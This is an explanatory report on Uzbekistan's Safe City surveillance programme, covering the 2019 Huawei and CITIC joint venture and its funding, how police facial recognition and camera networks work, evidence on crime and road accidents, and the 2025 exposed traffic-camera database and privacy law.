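# Huawei's Safe City project in Tashkent and AI-enabled policing in Uzbekistan

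## What did Uzbekistan agree with Huawei and its Chinese partners in 2019, and who was to pay?

Safe City is an Uzbek state programme to join police cameras, sensors and government databases into one public-security system. President Shavkat Mirziyoyev launched it in August 2017. In June 2019 an Uzbek state centre agreed to form a joint venture with two Chinese state-owned companies, the investment group CITIC and the optics maker Costar, to build the system in Tashkent, the capital. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, was to supply technology, and the announced investment was $300 million. The Interior Ministry now runs a national Safe City platform, on which the government counted 42,750 "intelligent" cameras in January 2026. The 2019 agreement is less well documented in public than many accounts suggest when they treat that platform as its product.

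The name "Safe City" causes some of the confusion because it is also a trade term. In 2005, two Chinese ministries began piloting "safe cities" across 22 provinces, as Sergey Sukhankin recounts in China Brief's *Tracking the Digital Component of the BRI in Central Asia, Part One*. Huawei was among the companies that built the surveillance networks that followed, and it now sells its own version abroad. According to the Uzbek news site UzDaily, Huawei showed a delegation visiting its Shenzhen headquarters a command centre, a video surveillance system, video analysis software and a large data store. It also invited them to see the product in use at a police centre in Longgang, a Shenzhen district of about 4.5 million people. An Uzbek official who speaks of "Safe City" may mean either Huawei's product or the state programme, regardless of who supplied its parts.

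### The 2017 resolution

President Mirziyoyev gave the programme its legal form in resolution PP-3245, *Постановление Президента Республики Узбекистан от 29 августа 2017 года №ПП-3245* (2017). He added public order to the duties of an information-security centre under the ministry for information technologies and told it to create a single "hardware and software complex". The complex had to connect the information systems of the police and other state bodies, video surveillance, devices that record offences, building security, early-warning systems, sensors with "intelligent analytics", crime-prevention databases, dispatch rooms and data centres. Much of the work was therefore to link systems, because a camera is more useful to the police when a dispatcher can see its picture and software can check a number plate in it against a register.

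Ministers and the heads of regional and city governments were personally responsible for delivering the programme on time. A coordinating commission was to decide on financing and could seek money from international financial institutions. Foreign specialists working on the project would get free visas. The government therefore expected foreign engineers, and hoped for foreign money, almost two years before it signed anything with CITIC. The published text is incomplete, as its third paragraph contains only the word "Secret".

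The plan had three stages, according to Kun.uz's *Huawei may be attracted to implement the “Safe city” project in Uzbekistan*. Tashkent was to have its complex by 2019, all regional centres and large cities between 2019 and 2021, and the whole country between 2021 and 2023. The timetable slipped almost at once. The contract for the project documents went out only at the end of 2018, and the company meant to build the Tashkent system did not exist even on paper until mid-2019.

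### From Bukhara to the joint venture

Huawei had a smaller project in Uzbekistan before the Tashkent agreement. In 2018 its local subsidiary, Huawei Tech Investment Tashkent, agreed with the state tourism committee and the Interior Ministry on a "Safe Tourism" pilot in Bukhara, a Silk Road city that draws many foreign visitors. China Brief lists equipment including a command centre, a wireless network for the services involved, a data centre, high-definition cameras with facial recognition (software that compares faces with stored ones), and software to analyse the data.

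Uzbek media attributed the choice of Huawei to its work in Dunhuang, a tourist city in north-west China, where its cameras had coped with extreme heat and tourist satisfaction reportedly exceeded 95 percent. Tourist satisfaction is very weak evidence about policing. The Diplomat's *China Dominates Digital Infrastructure in Uzbekistan* (2019) reports that Huawei worked with the Bukhara region on a test of facial recognition, so the pilot seems to have got at least that far. In 2021, China Brief still described its results as awaited. Bukhara is nonetheless the clearer case of Huawei's involvement, because a Huawei company was a party to the agreement there, alongside the ministry that controls the police.

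Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan, China create a JV to realize "Safe city" project in Tashkent* reports that PwC, the international auditing and consulting firm, won a tender at the end of 2018 to prepare the project documentation for the national programme, including the documents for Tashkent. According to the same article, the government also hoped that Siemens, the German engineering group, would invest in a pilot in Samarkand. Huawei was still a candidate in February 2019, when its new director in Uzbekistan, Liu Jiaxin, met the information technologies minister, Shukhrat Sadikov. They discussed "prospects" for cooperating on Safe City, and Liu said that Huawei was ready to deepen its relations with the Uzbek side.

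President Mirziyoyev visited Huawei's research and innovation centre on 25 April 2019, during a trip to Beijing for the Belt and Road forum, China's summit on its overseas infrastructure programme. He and the company's founder, Ren Zhengfei, discussed Safe City, electronic government and emergency medical services. The official account, the President of Uzbekistan's *President visits Huawei Innovation Center* (2019), ends with an agreement on "full-scale cooperation" in information technology but gives no sum, equipment list or delivery date. Most of Mirziyoyev's remarks in it concern training specialists and introducing 5G mobile networks faster.

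A delegation from CITIC, Costar and Costar's parent company, China South Industries Group, visited Uzbekistan from 17 to 21 June. On 20 June it signed the agreement to found the joint venture, as UzDaily's *A new joint venture is being created as part of the project* (2019) reported the next day. The Uzbek party was the Safe City centre under the information technologies ministry, and Sadikov attended the ceremony. Some reports name the ministry itself as the signatory, or give the date as 21 June. The venture's main task was to build and maintain the Safe City complex in Tashkent, with $300 million of direct investment and "advanced technologies and innovative solutions from Huawei".

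Kun.uz lists the state centre, CITIC Group and Costar Group as the company's founders, and mentions Huawei only as the source of the technical solutions. Nothing in the announcement made Huawei a founder, which would have meant putting in capital, owning a share and answering for the company's work. As a supplier, Huawei would have obligations to whoever bought from it.

The Diplomat could only forecast how the companies would divide the work. It expected that Costar would "likely" manufacture monitoring equipment inside Uzbekistan, while Huawei would "likely" integrate the systems, provide analytical support and manage the information coming from them. Some later writers present this forecast as fact. Huawei's expected role in managing information matters most for civil liberties, because a contractor that manages police data may also be able to see it. The June announcement does not mention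 data. Reports of the signing mention the tender that PwC won, but none for the work of CITIC, Costar and Huawei.

### Two sums that became one

The two figures reported for the deal, $300 million and $1 billion, both date from the same week in April 2019. On 26 April, Fakhri Vakilov of Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency, summarised Uzbek reports on the president's meetings in China. According to *Huawei and other Chinese companies to invest over $1 B* (Vakilov, 2019), Chinese companies planned to put $300 million into the first phase of Safe City. The total "may be brought to $1 billion" by the end of 2020, and would also fund e-government, the digital economy, telemedicine and internet telephony. The investors in this wider plan were Huawei and CITIC Guoan Information Technology, a different company from the CITIC Group that signed in June. The article is inconsistent about the larger figure,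 with the companies planning to invest "over" $1 billion in the opening sentence, but the total only possibly reaching $1 billion further down.

The June reports presented the two figures separately. Vakilov linked the $300 million to the joint venture and said the billion-dollar plan had become known during the president's visit. The Diplomat treated the $300 million as part of the billion, which fits the April wording best. On either reading, up to $700 million of the billion was for something other than the first phase of Safe City, and the whole billion was a plan with a target date.

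Press reports later that year dropped the distinction. In August, Yau Tsz Yan, a researcher at the OSCE Academy in Bishkek, wrote in The Diplomat (2019) that Huawei had "closed a $1 billion deal" with the Uzbek government in April to further its surveillance operations. The article treated the plan as a closed deal and left out CITIC and the non-police projects. It described "some 883 cameras" as already in place in Tashkent and due for further development with Huawei's backing. By November, the cameras were being reported as the purchase itself. AKIpress' *China's surveillance state has eyes on Central Asia* (2019), a Kyrgyz agency's digest of an article in the American magazine Foreign Policy, says Huawei closed a $1 billion deal to build a traffic-monitoring system "involving some 883 cameras".

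The cost per camera gives reason to doubt this version. A billion dollars for 883 cameras is more than $1.1 million each, and even the $300 million would be about $340,000 each. Servers, cabling, software and a control room are expensive, but a figure that high for a traffic system would need an explanation, and the AKIpress digest gives none.

In 2021, China Brief gave another version, in which the Chinese side first pledged more than $300 million and later raised the pledge to $1 billion. Vakilov's April report does not support this sequence, because it already gives both figures together.

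### Investment or loan?

The announcements call the $300 million "direct investment". A direct investor founds a business abroad or buys a share of one, receives part of the profits, and loses its money if the business fails. A lender is owed fixed repayments with interest whether or not the project works. If the announcements described the money accurately, Uzbekistan took on no debt for that sum by signing.

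For comparison, the main terms of a loan agreed the same summer are public. The China Development Bank, a state bank, agreed to lend $40 million to Uzbektelecom, the state telecoms operator, to modernise its network. Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan plans to purchase Huawei equipment for development of 5G networks* (2019) gives the terms from a draft government decree: five years, with a grace period of 18 months, at a six-month reference rate plus 4.2 percent a year. One percentage point of that 4.2 percent went to an Uzbek state bank as its margin. AidData's *CDB provides $40 million loan to Uzbektelecom for 5G Telecommunications Infrastructure Project*, an entry in a database of Chinese overseas finance, puts the full rate at about 6.4 percent, with the first repayment due in January 2021 and the last in July 2024.

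Nobody published comparable details for the joint venture when it was signed. The June announcements give neither the partners' shares in the company nor a schedule for paying in the capital. They don't specify whether the $300 million would come as cash or as equipment, which a direct investor can also contribute. They also don't explain how the Chinese partners would get their money back. Because a police camera network, unlike a toll road, has no paying customers, any return would probably have had to come from the Uzbek state, for instance as fees for building and maintaining the system or as a share of the fines it produced. The partners could also have earned money by selling their own equipment to the venture. So the Chinese partners were to pay first, through "direct Chinese investment", but Uzbek taxpayers and drivers may well have been meant to pay later.

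### Did the money arrive?

No known public source shows that the partners registered the joint venture, paid in the $300 million or handed over a finished system in Tashkent. Russian- and Uzbek-language news coverage of the company appears to end with the 2019 announcements. The Chinese partners' company filings would be the natural place to check.

Later accounts mostly describe plans. In August 2019, two months after the signing, Prime Minister Abdulla Aripov toured Huawei's exhibition hall in Shenzhen, where, according to Huawei (2019), he was briefed on the company's concepts for the "safe" city, the "smart" city and e-government. In February 2020, The Diplomat's *Before and Beyond 5G* (2020) still described the $300 million as something China had "committed to invest". The only sign of progress it reported was a remark by Aripov that special cameras had registered 900,000 visitors to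 Tashkent City, a district of the capital, on New Year's Eve. The article suggested that he "might have inadvertently indicated" a successful Huawei-led pilot. That is possible, but many manufacturers make cameras that can count a crowd, and Aripov's remark did not identify the supplier. A year later, after the end-2020 target date had passed, China Brief wrote that CITIC, Costar and Costar's parent were "expected to play a major role".

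The legal weight of the June document is uncertain. UzDaily calls it both an agreement and a memorandum "of association", which would normally be a company's founding contract. The notes to AidData's loan entry refer to a memorandum of understanding between the ministry and CITIC, which usually binds nobody to pay. UzDaily's report came a day after the ceremony and names the parties more exactly, so it deserves more trust on this point, but even a founding contract would not show that the company was registered or funded.

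The silence about the venture since 2019 is some evidence, though not strong, that it did not go ahead as announced. An investment of $300 million is large for Uzbekistan, and a government that publicised the signing had good reason to publicise the opening. But states often keep police technology contracts secret, and the partners could have changed the financing or split the work into smaller purchases without telling anyone. The later growth of the camera network does not show whether the venture went ahead, because the state could have bought those cameras by other routes and from other makers.

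### Fines, phone fees and the state's own money

Domestic financing is better documented, at least in its rules. Under PP-3245, the centre responsible for Safe City receives ten percent of the fines people pay for offences the system detects. The money covers the centre's running costs, wages, staff incentive pay, equipment and supplies.

If the fines fall short, a state fund for information and communication technologies makes up the difference. From January 2018, the fund also received 70 percent of the fee that mobile operators pay the state for the use of subscriber numbers. It could spend this money on investment projects in e-government and public-order technology as well. The body of the resolution does not give a total price for the Safe City complex.

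The ten percent rule gives the centre a financial interest in the number of offences its cameras record. Because its bonuses depend partly on fines, the centre has a reason to put cameras where drivers break rules most often, even if accidents and crimes happen elsewhere. The resolution alone does not show whether the centre acted on that incentive. The rule may also have mattered to the joint venture, since the centre collected the fine money and was to be one of the venture's three founders, but no published term connects the two.

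The Interior Ministry's purchasing has since led to a criminal case. Асқаров (2026) reported in *Bekmurod Abdullayev va boshqalarga oid ish sudga chiqdi* that the case involves 186 billion soums (about $15 million) of allegedly embezzled procurement money and that a court was due to hear it on 29 July 2026, with former deputy minister Bekmurod Abdullaev among 16 defendants. No verdict is publicly known. According to Kun.uz's *Former Deputy Interior Minister detained in major state procurement corruption case*, the alleged scheme passed off locally made traffic lights and other road equipment as imports at inflated prices. Neither report connects the scheme with Safe City cameras.

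## How does the camera system work, how far has it spread and does it reduce crime?

The clearest public account of how police in Uzbekistan find suspects and violations in camera footage dates from 2019 and concerns police minibuses. According to Tashkent Times, the minibuses carried cameras with a 360-degree view and a link to the police database. When the software detected a wanted person's face or a traffic violation, it saved an image and sent an alert with the location. The fixed cameras probably work in much the same way, but no detailed technical description of them is publicly known. Where details are missing, the steps below describe how such systems generally work.

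### From a face to a patrol car

Suppose a man walks past a camera at the entrance to a mahalla, the neighbourhood community that is Uzbekistan's smallest unit of policing. Software on the camera or on a server searches the video for faces. When it finds his, it crops and straightens the image and converts it into a list of numbers, often several hundred long. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar lists, even if the light and angle differ.

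The software compares the list of numbers describing a face on camera with the stored list for every face on a watchlist, the set of people the police are looking for. It gives each pair a similarity score and raises an alert if a score exceeds a threshold. A low threshold catches more wanted people, but also more strangers who resemble them. Number plates are easier because the software only has to read the characters and look them up in a register, although dirt or a bad angle can make it misread a digit.

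It is unclear whose faces are on the watchlist, because no known source establishes which of the authorities' lists the cameras search. The Interior Ministry and the State Security Service keep a public register of people wanted mainly for serious offences such as murder and terrorism, according to the Danish Immigration Service's *Uzbekistan fundamental freedoms and migration* (2026). A researcher interviewed for that report said the authorities reportedly keep internal lists as well.

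An alert means only that two faces look alike. Before a dispatcher sends a patrol, an officer should compare the two pictures and look for other reasons to believe the match. In 2019, staff on the police buses could establish someone's identity "in a couple of minutes", according to Kun.uz's *Police of Tashkent now possess mini buses with face recognition technology*. This suggests that people took part in the check. Public accounts don't explain who checks an alert today, or whether a patrol may stop someone on the alert alone. Traffic enforcement seems to be more automated. The President of Uzbekistan's *Additional measures for ensuring road traffic safety determined* (July 2025) refers to "decision-making using artificial intelligence" as well as automatic recording of violations.

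### How many alerts would be right?

The officer's check matters because wanted people are rare in a crowd, so false alarms can outnumber correct matches. In a hypothetical city, using figures that don't come from Uzbekistan, cameras scan 500,000 faces a day, including those of five wanted people. If the software recognises 90 percent of wanted people and raises a false alarm for one face in 10,000, it produces about 50 false alarms a day and four or five correct matches.

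- False alerts: 500,000 × 1/10,000 = 50 a day
- True alerts: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 a day
- Share of alerts that are right: 4.5 / (50 + 4.5) ≈ 8 percent, or about 1 in 12

So software that wrongly flags one face in 10,000 would point to the wrong person in about eleven of every twelve alerts. Recognising all five wanted people would barely change this (5 right alerts out of 55). Cutting false alarms to one face in 100,000 would make nearly half of the alerts right.

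A longer watchlist also produces more false alarms, because the software compares each passer-by with every face on the list and any of them could be a chance resemblance. If the match threshold stays the same, doubling the list roughly doubles the false alarms. If a long list consisted of people who seldom pass a camera, most alarms would be false.

Uzbekistan has published no known error rates for police facial recognition, either for false alarms or for wanted people whom the software misses. The size of the watchlist and the number of faces scanned are also unknown, so nobody outside the ministry can do this calculation with real figures. There is some evidence of mistakes in traffic enforcement. UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Reports Drop in Traffic Accidents After Radar Expansion* reports that members of parliament asked the ministry in 2026 to reduce errors in the automated systems after residents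 complained about speed cameras, but it gives no count of the errors.

### Kalkon and the Tashkent police centre

On 12 December 2023, President Mirziyoyev visited the control centre where Tashkent police coordinate their patrols. Its staff work from an electronic map that draws on 55 databases, according to the President of Uzbekistan (2023). The databases come from the ministries of internal affairs, justice, health, transport and emergency situations, the National Guard, the Tax Committee and other agencies. The centre is also linked to the land cadastre and to the E-manzil ("address"), E-mehmon ("guest") and Shakl-1 ("form 1") systems.

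The official account names the agencies but doesn't specify which of their records are included. A health ministry database could hold ambulance call-outs, which a dispatcher clearly needs, or patients' diagnoses, which are mostly unnecessary for dispatch. Tax Committee files could likewise show the police who owns a shop or what its owner earns.

Software called Kalkon, Uzbek for "shield", combines the map, the databases and the video, and has automatic tools for assessing the crime situation. Commanders can follow officers on the street in real time and direct them to an incident. Young participants in a state training project, "One Million Programmers", developed Kalkon for the centre, so this layer of the system is, at least officially, Uzbek work.

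The centre had 7,300 connected cameras, from "more than 10 thousand" residential and other sites. These figures are hard to reconcile, since each connected site would need at least one camera. The account of the visit does not mention facial recognition.

### From police buses to a national platform

Facial recognition reached Tashkent's streets in 2019, when police in nine of the city's 11 districts received the minibuses and some metro stations began testing cameras that could recognise wanted people. Larger plans followed in 2022. Biometric Update's *Uzbekistan plans broad facial recognition deployment, social media photos in database* described a national plan to let police identify suspects and missing people by fingerprint or face. That August, a specialist from the Interior Ministry's cybersecurity centre presented a concept for a biometric "face recognition and control" system to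 the Tashkent city council. He said it would help against infectious diseases, unrest, crime and terrorism, according to Kun.uz's *Tashkent to introduce face recognition system based on biometric data*. It is unclear whether the city built this as a separate system or the idea became part of Safe City.

A national monitoring centre started work in March 2024. According to *President Briefed with Work Done in Sphere of Public Security* (President of Uzbekistan, 2024), it was connected to more than 6,000 "smart" cameras, 25 Interior Ministry information systems and 77 belonging to other ministries and agencies. Its staff also monitor and grade more than 10,000 police crime-prevention inspectors.

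Mirziyoyev then signed a presidential resolution on the ministry's digital transformation on 30 April 2025. It set up a department whose tasks include using AI for public safety and crime prevention, Tashkent Times reported. Between 2025 and 2027 the ministry must merge its information systems, databases and data centres into one system that uses AI, according to the state news agency UzA's *Analysis of criminogenic situations to be automated within the information infrastructure* (2025). Police will then be able to pull data from ten other government agencies without requesting it each time. The resolution also requires the ministry to compile crime statistics "without human intervention", which could make the figures harder to manipulate, though only if officers enter the underlying cases honestly.

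Meanwhile, the ministry was installing cameras in residential areas. It grades mahallas (neighbourhoods) green, yellow or red by their level of crime, and in the eastern region of Andijan it planned 1,952 cameras for 118 red ones. By April 2025 it had installed 795 cameras with face and number-plate recognition in 39 of them, or about 20 per neighbourhood, according to the Safe City Systems Development Center's *The "Safe Digital Mahalla" concept will be implemented in Andijan* (2025).

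In January 2026, the government counted 13 data centres, one electronic map and 17 fire-safety monitoring systems in the national platform, besides the 42,750 cameras. The President of Uzbekistan's *President reviews activities of Tashkent city Security Service* (2026) also described Kalkon as "fully operational" in all regional police departments. But a department can have the software before every local camera feeds into it. In June, the governor of Jizzakh region was still telling officials to finish installing cameras and connect existing equipment to Kalkon by 1 July, according to UzA's *Kameralar, nazorat va mas’uliyat* (2026). In September, Fergana region was still looking for foreign investors for its own Safe City traffic project, according to UzA's *«Xavfsiz shahar»* (2026).

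In 2026, specialists surveyed streets and shopping areas in Tashkent's Chilanzar district for camera sites with reliable power and internet, according to the Safe City Systems Development Center's *Step-by-Step Implementation of the “Safe City” Concept in Chilanzar district* (2026). In Mirabad, another Tashkent district, they inspected cameras near schools, shops and mahalla entrances and found that the equipment met the technical standards, but the inspection did not test its effect on crime. Gov.uz's *A video surveillance system with intelligent technology is being implemented* (2026) presented Mirabad as a model for the rest of the country.

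The police have also found new uses for the cameras. Since March 2026, traffic cameras have used facial recognition to find drivers who have lost their licences, according to Turkmenportal's *In Uzbekistan, traffic cameras will begin automatically identifying drivers* (2026). Number plates identify only the car, not the driver. A false match could lead to serious penalties, as the fine is about 20.6 million soums (roughly $1,700) and a repeat offence can bring up to three years in prison. In September the president's administration announced new deputy police chiefs for Andijan city and two nearby districts, who will use AI to analyse street-camera data and plan how to prevent hooliganism, theft and road accidents. UzA's *Jamoat xavfsizligini ta’minlashda raqamli texnoogiyalar imkoniyatlaridan keng foydalaniladi* (2026) reported that other regions were to follow by the end of the year. The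 National Guard is testing drones and ground robots with AI for Tashkent's parks, according to UZ24's *Toshkent bog‘larida jamoat tartibini robotlar nazorat qilishi mumkin* (2026).

Some traffic cameras belong to private businesses. Since March 2021, entrepreneurs have been able to buy camera sites at auction and keep 25 percent of the fines, according to Kun.uz's *Private business entities permitted to install traffic cameras and radars on roads* (2021). They earn more where more drivers break the rules, as does the Safe City centre, which receives ten percent. In May 2025 the government ordered an inspection of every road camera, the removal of those that broke the standards, and measures against misuse by private operators, according to Kun.uz's *Government to dismantle unauthorized and non-compliant traffic cameras* (2025). From 1 November 2026, private cameras may also record drivers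 and front-seat passengers without seat belts, according to Nuz.uz's *Частные камеры в Узбекистане начнут фиксировать непристёгнутых водителей* (2026).

These counts can't be combined to measure the network's growth. The Tashkent centre had 7,300 cameras in December 2023, yet six months later the national centre had only "more than 6 thousand". The country can't have had fewer cameras than its capital, so the figures must cover different kinds of camera or different connections. The rise from 6,000 to 42,750 in 19 months therefore doesn't show that the network grew sevenfold. Officials may have installed many new cameras, connected old ones, or counted more types as "intelligent". The January 2026 account lists cameras that rotate, recognise faces or read plates but doesn't give the number with each function, so 42,750 can't be taken as the number of facial-recognition cameras in Uzbekistan.

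### Has crime fallen because of the cameras?

In 2019, recorded crimes on the Tashkent metro fell from 1,253 to 670, or by 46.5 percent, and police detained 12 wanted people, according to Kun.uz's *Security cameras with face recognition function installed at metro stations in Tashkent*. Those arrests can't explain much of the fall, because each of the 12 would have had to commit almost 50 crimes a year on the metro to account for all of it. Thieves may have stayed away because they had heard about the new cameras. But the face-recognition cameras were on trial at only some stations, and the metro was installing other modern cameras and a central video room at the same time.

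Some metro stations had smart cameras and others did not, so comparing the two groups would have helped to separate these causes. If crime had fallen by 50 percent at the trial stations and by 45 percent at the rest, for example, the smart cameras could have accounted for about five percentage points of the fall, and the rest would have had other causes. (These figures are invented, as the metro's results by station are not publicly known.) National figures allow a much cruder comparison. Registered crime fell by about 6 percent nationwide in 2019, according to the National Statistics Committee's *Number of registered crimes (by region)*, so something specific to the metro probably did affect its figures. It could have been more officers, ordinary cameras or a change in how police recorded thefts.

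Because cameras go to the worst places first, a fair test of their effect would compare red mahallas that have cameras with red mahallas that don't. A mahalla that turns red after an unusually bad year will often have less crime the next year, with or without cameras. Andijan would have been a good place to make the comparison in April 2025, when 39 of the 118 red mahallas in the plan had cameras and 79 did not. No such study is publicly known.

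The claims for the Tashkent police centre are harder to test. By December 2023 it had helped to solve 925 crimes "in hot pursuit", meaning soon after they happened, but the official account doesn't give the period covered or how many of these crimes the police would have solved anyway. They may have solved many of them without the centre, since the ministry reported solving 92.4 percent of all cases in 2024, according to Kun.uz's *Crime rate in Uzbekistan* (2025). Police also caught 8,736 wanted people in 2024 and 9,921 in 2025, but neither that article nor UzDaily's *Uzbek Senate Reviews Crime Prevention Measures*, the source of the 2025 figure, gives how many were found by camera.

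The centre was also said to have cut arrival times to between three and five minutes. Two years later, on 27 January 2026, Mirziyoyev announced a new system for Chilanzar that would get patrols to an incident within five minutes, according to *President of Uzbekistan chaired a videoconference meeting on creating a safe environment* (2026) by Dunyo IA, the foreign ministry's news agency. He would have had little reason to set that target if patrols were already arriving that fast across the city. The earlier figure may have described only the best cases or only some districts.

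On the same day that officials showed him the Safe City platform, the president also criticised the deputy interior minister responsible for information technology over a lack of "tangible results" in digitalisation. He said that law enforcement in the capital had the staff and equipment but was failing to keep pace with change, and the head of the city's police received a reprimand. Of the country's 208 districts, Chilanzar had the most cases of domestic violence, robbery and hooliganism, though these rankings seem to use case counts and so partly reflect the district's population. The president's criticism is better evidence than the ministry's praise of itself, because he had every reason to present his own programme as a success. However, it was also partly a way of disciplining officials in public, and it concerned digitalisation in general.

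National crime totals have risen, but they are a poor measure of the cameras' effect. The National Statistics Committee counted 46,089 registered crimes in 2019, 111,082 in 2021 and 155,002 in 2025. The steep rise in the first two years is probably due partly to how police register crimes. Much of the total is also fraud, and street cameras can't prevent online theft from bank accounts. A better measure is what the ministry calls "preventable" crime, which makes up roughly a quarter of the total and fell by 4.6 percent in 2025. The ministry credited preventive work in the mahallas generally, which includes much more than cameras.

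Some official figures can't serve as evidence because they depend on counting crimes that did not happen, which nobody can do. According to the ministry's figures in Fergana's *Uzbekistan Blocks $2.4 Billion in Illegal Outflows and 18,800 Suspicious Bank Cards*, for example, the police "prevented" 87 percent of crimes in the first half of 2026.

The most recent evidence comes from Mirabad, the intended model district. Nuz.uz's *Преступность в Мирабадском районе столицы встревожила сенаторов* (2026) reported that in October 2026, eight months after the camera inspection, senators complained that the district had 182.3 preventable crimes per 100,000 residents, 39 percent above the Tashkent average of 131.5. This doesn't prove that the cameras failed, because Mirabad was already a concern in February and might have had more crime without them, but it makes the district a poor example of the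 system's benefits.

### Traffic cameras and road accidents

Cameras more plausibly improve safety on the roads, where a driver who expects a fine has an immediate reason to slow down. In September 2023, officials reported at a meeting with the president that accidents had fallen by 30 percent where cameras were installed. But the government had cut the urban speed limit from 70 to 60 kilometres per hour that April, and Kun.uz's *Road accidents decreased by 30% after reducing the speed limit* (2023) attributed the fall to the lower limit. The cameras may have made drivers obey the new limit. To separate the two effects, the police would need accident figures from similar roads with the lower limit but no cameras.

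As with the red mahallas, some of these places would probably have improved anyway, because the Interior Ministry uses past accidents to decide where to put cameras.

The country had more than 2,500 traffic cameras and radars at the time of that claim, and 5,425 enforcement systems by 2026. Accidents nationwide fell only 1.5 percent in 2025, from 9,364 to 9,226, according to the National Statistics Committee's *Total traffic accidents (quarterly)* (2026). There were 15 percent fewer accidents in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The ministry reported a fall of 17.7 percent for the first four months and credited the cameras and better roads. It put up 78,844 new road signs and 1,081 sets of traffic lights between 2022 and 2025.

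Drivers also began to receive penalty points in June 2025. Accidents fell by 6.3 percent over the following five months, according to Kun.uz's *Road accidents drop after introduction of penalty point system in Uzbekistan* (2025). The points may not have caused the decline, and it did not last through the year. Official quarterly figures imply about 3 percent more accidents in the last quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2024.

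Kun.uz's *Do investments save lives?* (2025) found that, over the long term, the rate of road deaths and injuries fell from about four per 10,000 people in 2014 to 2.3 in 2024, although car ownership nearly doubled between 2015 and 2025. But accidents were already falling steadily before 2020, when there was no large camera network to explain the decline. The figures may also be unreliable. An expert from Japan's development agency, which ran a road-safety project with Uzbekistan from 2023 to 2026, said the country needed to improve how it collects accident data, according to UzDaily's *JICA Road Safety Project in Uzbekistan Introduces New Approaches to Data Collection*.

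## What have journalists and rights groups found about privacy and civil liberties?

The best-documented privacy failure in Uzbek policing involved traffic cameras, which officials credit with making the roads safer. In December 2025 the American technology site TechCrunch reported that anyone on the internet could access a police database of vehicle images because it had no password. Rights groups have documented many prosecutions of government critics, but no publicly known case shows the police using Safe City cameras to find or convict a critic.

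### The open database

Security researcher Anurag Sen discovered the database, and journalist Zack Whittaker reported on it for TechCrunch. It held millions of images and videos, detailed records of vehicle movements and the cameras' exact coordinates, according to Kun.uz's *Interior Ministry responds to reports on alleged vulnerabilities in road camera platform* (2025). The cameras took high-resolution pictures of number plates and of the people inside the cars. UzDaily's *Uzbekistan's National Vehicle Tracking System Exposed Online* reports about 100 cameras along highways and main city roads in places including Tashkent and Jizzakh. They monitored for drivers who ran red lights or didn't wear seat belts, unregistered vehicles and movements at night.

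A single record of this kind shows only that a certain car passed a certain camera at a certain time, but anyone who sorts the records by number plate can trace the car's journeys. TechCrunch followed one driver this way over six months. A car that passes the same junction at eight every weekday morning probably belongs to someone who works nearby, and a regular evening trip across the city might reveal a relationship or attendance at a prayer meeting.

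The news summaries differ on the scale of the exposure. UzDaily described data on millions of vehicles, while Kun.uz described millions of images and videos. Cameras can take hundreds of images of one car in a few months, so Kun.uz's description could fit far fewer drivers.

TechCrunch identified the system's developer as Maxvision, a company based in Shenzhen, which is also Huawei's home city. The Interior Ministry's Department of Public Security operated the system. The department also runs the national monitoring centre that opened in March 2024, according to President.uz (2024), but no public evidence shows that the exposed database fed that centre. The case therefore provides some evidence about how the police and their suppliers protect camera data, but very little about Huawei.

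### The ministry's two answers

The Interior Ministry responded within about two days, in a written statement and at a press briefing. In the written statement, which was about the website where drivers look up their fines, the ministry denied any leak. Each set of pictures on that website has its own link, printed as a QR code on the penalty notice. According to UzDaily's *Uzbek Ministry of Internal Affairs Denies Reports of Data Leak*, the state Cybersecurity Center received an inquiry from Whittaker on 17 December, checked the website, found no exposed personal data and replied to him.

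At the briefing, Lieutenant Colonel Sukhrob Tursunov of the Road Safety Service said the journalists had found a "sandbox", a test server on which the service tries out new cameras with "simulated materials", usually for ten days. Tashkent Times also reported his claim that the system records only the moment of a violation and doesn't track vehicles. The statement denied that anything was exposed, but Tursunov accepted that outsiders had reached a real server and disputed what was on it.

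Tursunov had a good answer on the size of the system. The country had more than 5,000 traffic cameras at the time, and TechCrunch described about 100, or 2 percent, so Sen can't have opened the whole national network. Tursunov also pointed out that online maps and radar detectors already make camera locations public.

His other answers are weaker. A ten-day trial with simulated material doesn't explain six months of records of one driver's journeys. If the service was testing its software on live traffic, the server held records of real people.

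Tursunov also said that the server held no personal data, only photographs of vehicles, and that a number plate isn't personal information. But he said the service was testing the detection of unfastened seat belts, which requires a picture of the people in the front seats. The police can also look up a plate in the vehicle register to find the owner's name, as they do when issuing fines.

The denial of tracking is the hardest to accept, because Tursunov also mentioned servers that "record vehicle movements". He said these are separate from the test server and sit in a closed network that nobody can reach from abroad. If Tashkent Times translated him accurately, the police keep records of where vehicles go. They may well keep them to issue fines, but an officer could also use them to trace where a journalist's car went over a week.

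No independent examination of the server is publicly known, and it is not publicly known whether anyone besides Sen and TechCrunch copied the data. TechCrunch's account is still more convincing than the ministry's on the main point, that strangers could access records of real journeys, because the ministry's two explanations contradict each other and neither addresses the six months of journeys.

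Another exposure is possible because there are many systems to protect. Tursunov said the country uses 14 different traffic camera systems, including Chinese, Russian and Belarusian ones, and private businesses own some of the cameras. The ministry says every system passes a three-stage security assessment before it goes into use. Kun.uz reported that in May 2025, months before the exposure, the government promised measures to protect personal data collected by road cameras.

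### What the law requires of the police

Uzbekistan's personal data law took effect in October 2019 and applies to data processing by any means, according to *Data Protection in Uzbekistan*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political freedom, wrote in its 2024 report on the country's internet that the law doesn't apply to personal data obtained by law enforcement authorities and makes further exceptions for state security. (The same report also says that Uzbekistan has no data protection legislation, contradicting its own description of the law.) A later revision also exempted information on defence and national security, according to Legal 500's *Amendments and Additions Introduced to the Law "On Personal Data"*.

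This exemption makes consent, the usual question about biometric data, almost irrelevant to police cameras. It appears to free the police from asking passers-by for whatever permission a bank needs before it scans a customer's face. It is less clear how the exemption applies to a business that owns a traffic camera and passes its pictures to the police.

Other rules deal with data storage. Since January 2023, government regulations have set levels of protection for personal data and requirements for devices that hold biometric data outside databases, according to DataGuidance. UzDaily reported in *Uzbekistan Allows Offshore Storage of PayPal and Apple Pay Data* that an amendment published in March 2026 lets companies keep most personal data abroad but requires biometric data to stay in Uzbekistan. These rules can make theft harder, but they don't limit whom an officer may look up, and a server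 inside the country can still be open to anyone on the internet if it has no password.

The rules for traffic cameras, in a Cabinet resolution of April 2021, specify what the record of a violation must contain:

- three photographs: the general scene, the vehicle and its number plate
- a video of six to ten seconds
- the time, address and GPS coordinates
- the vehicle's speed

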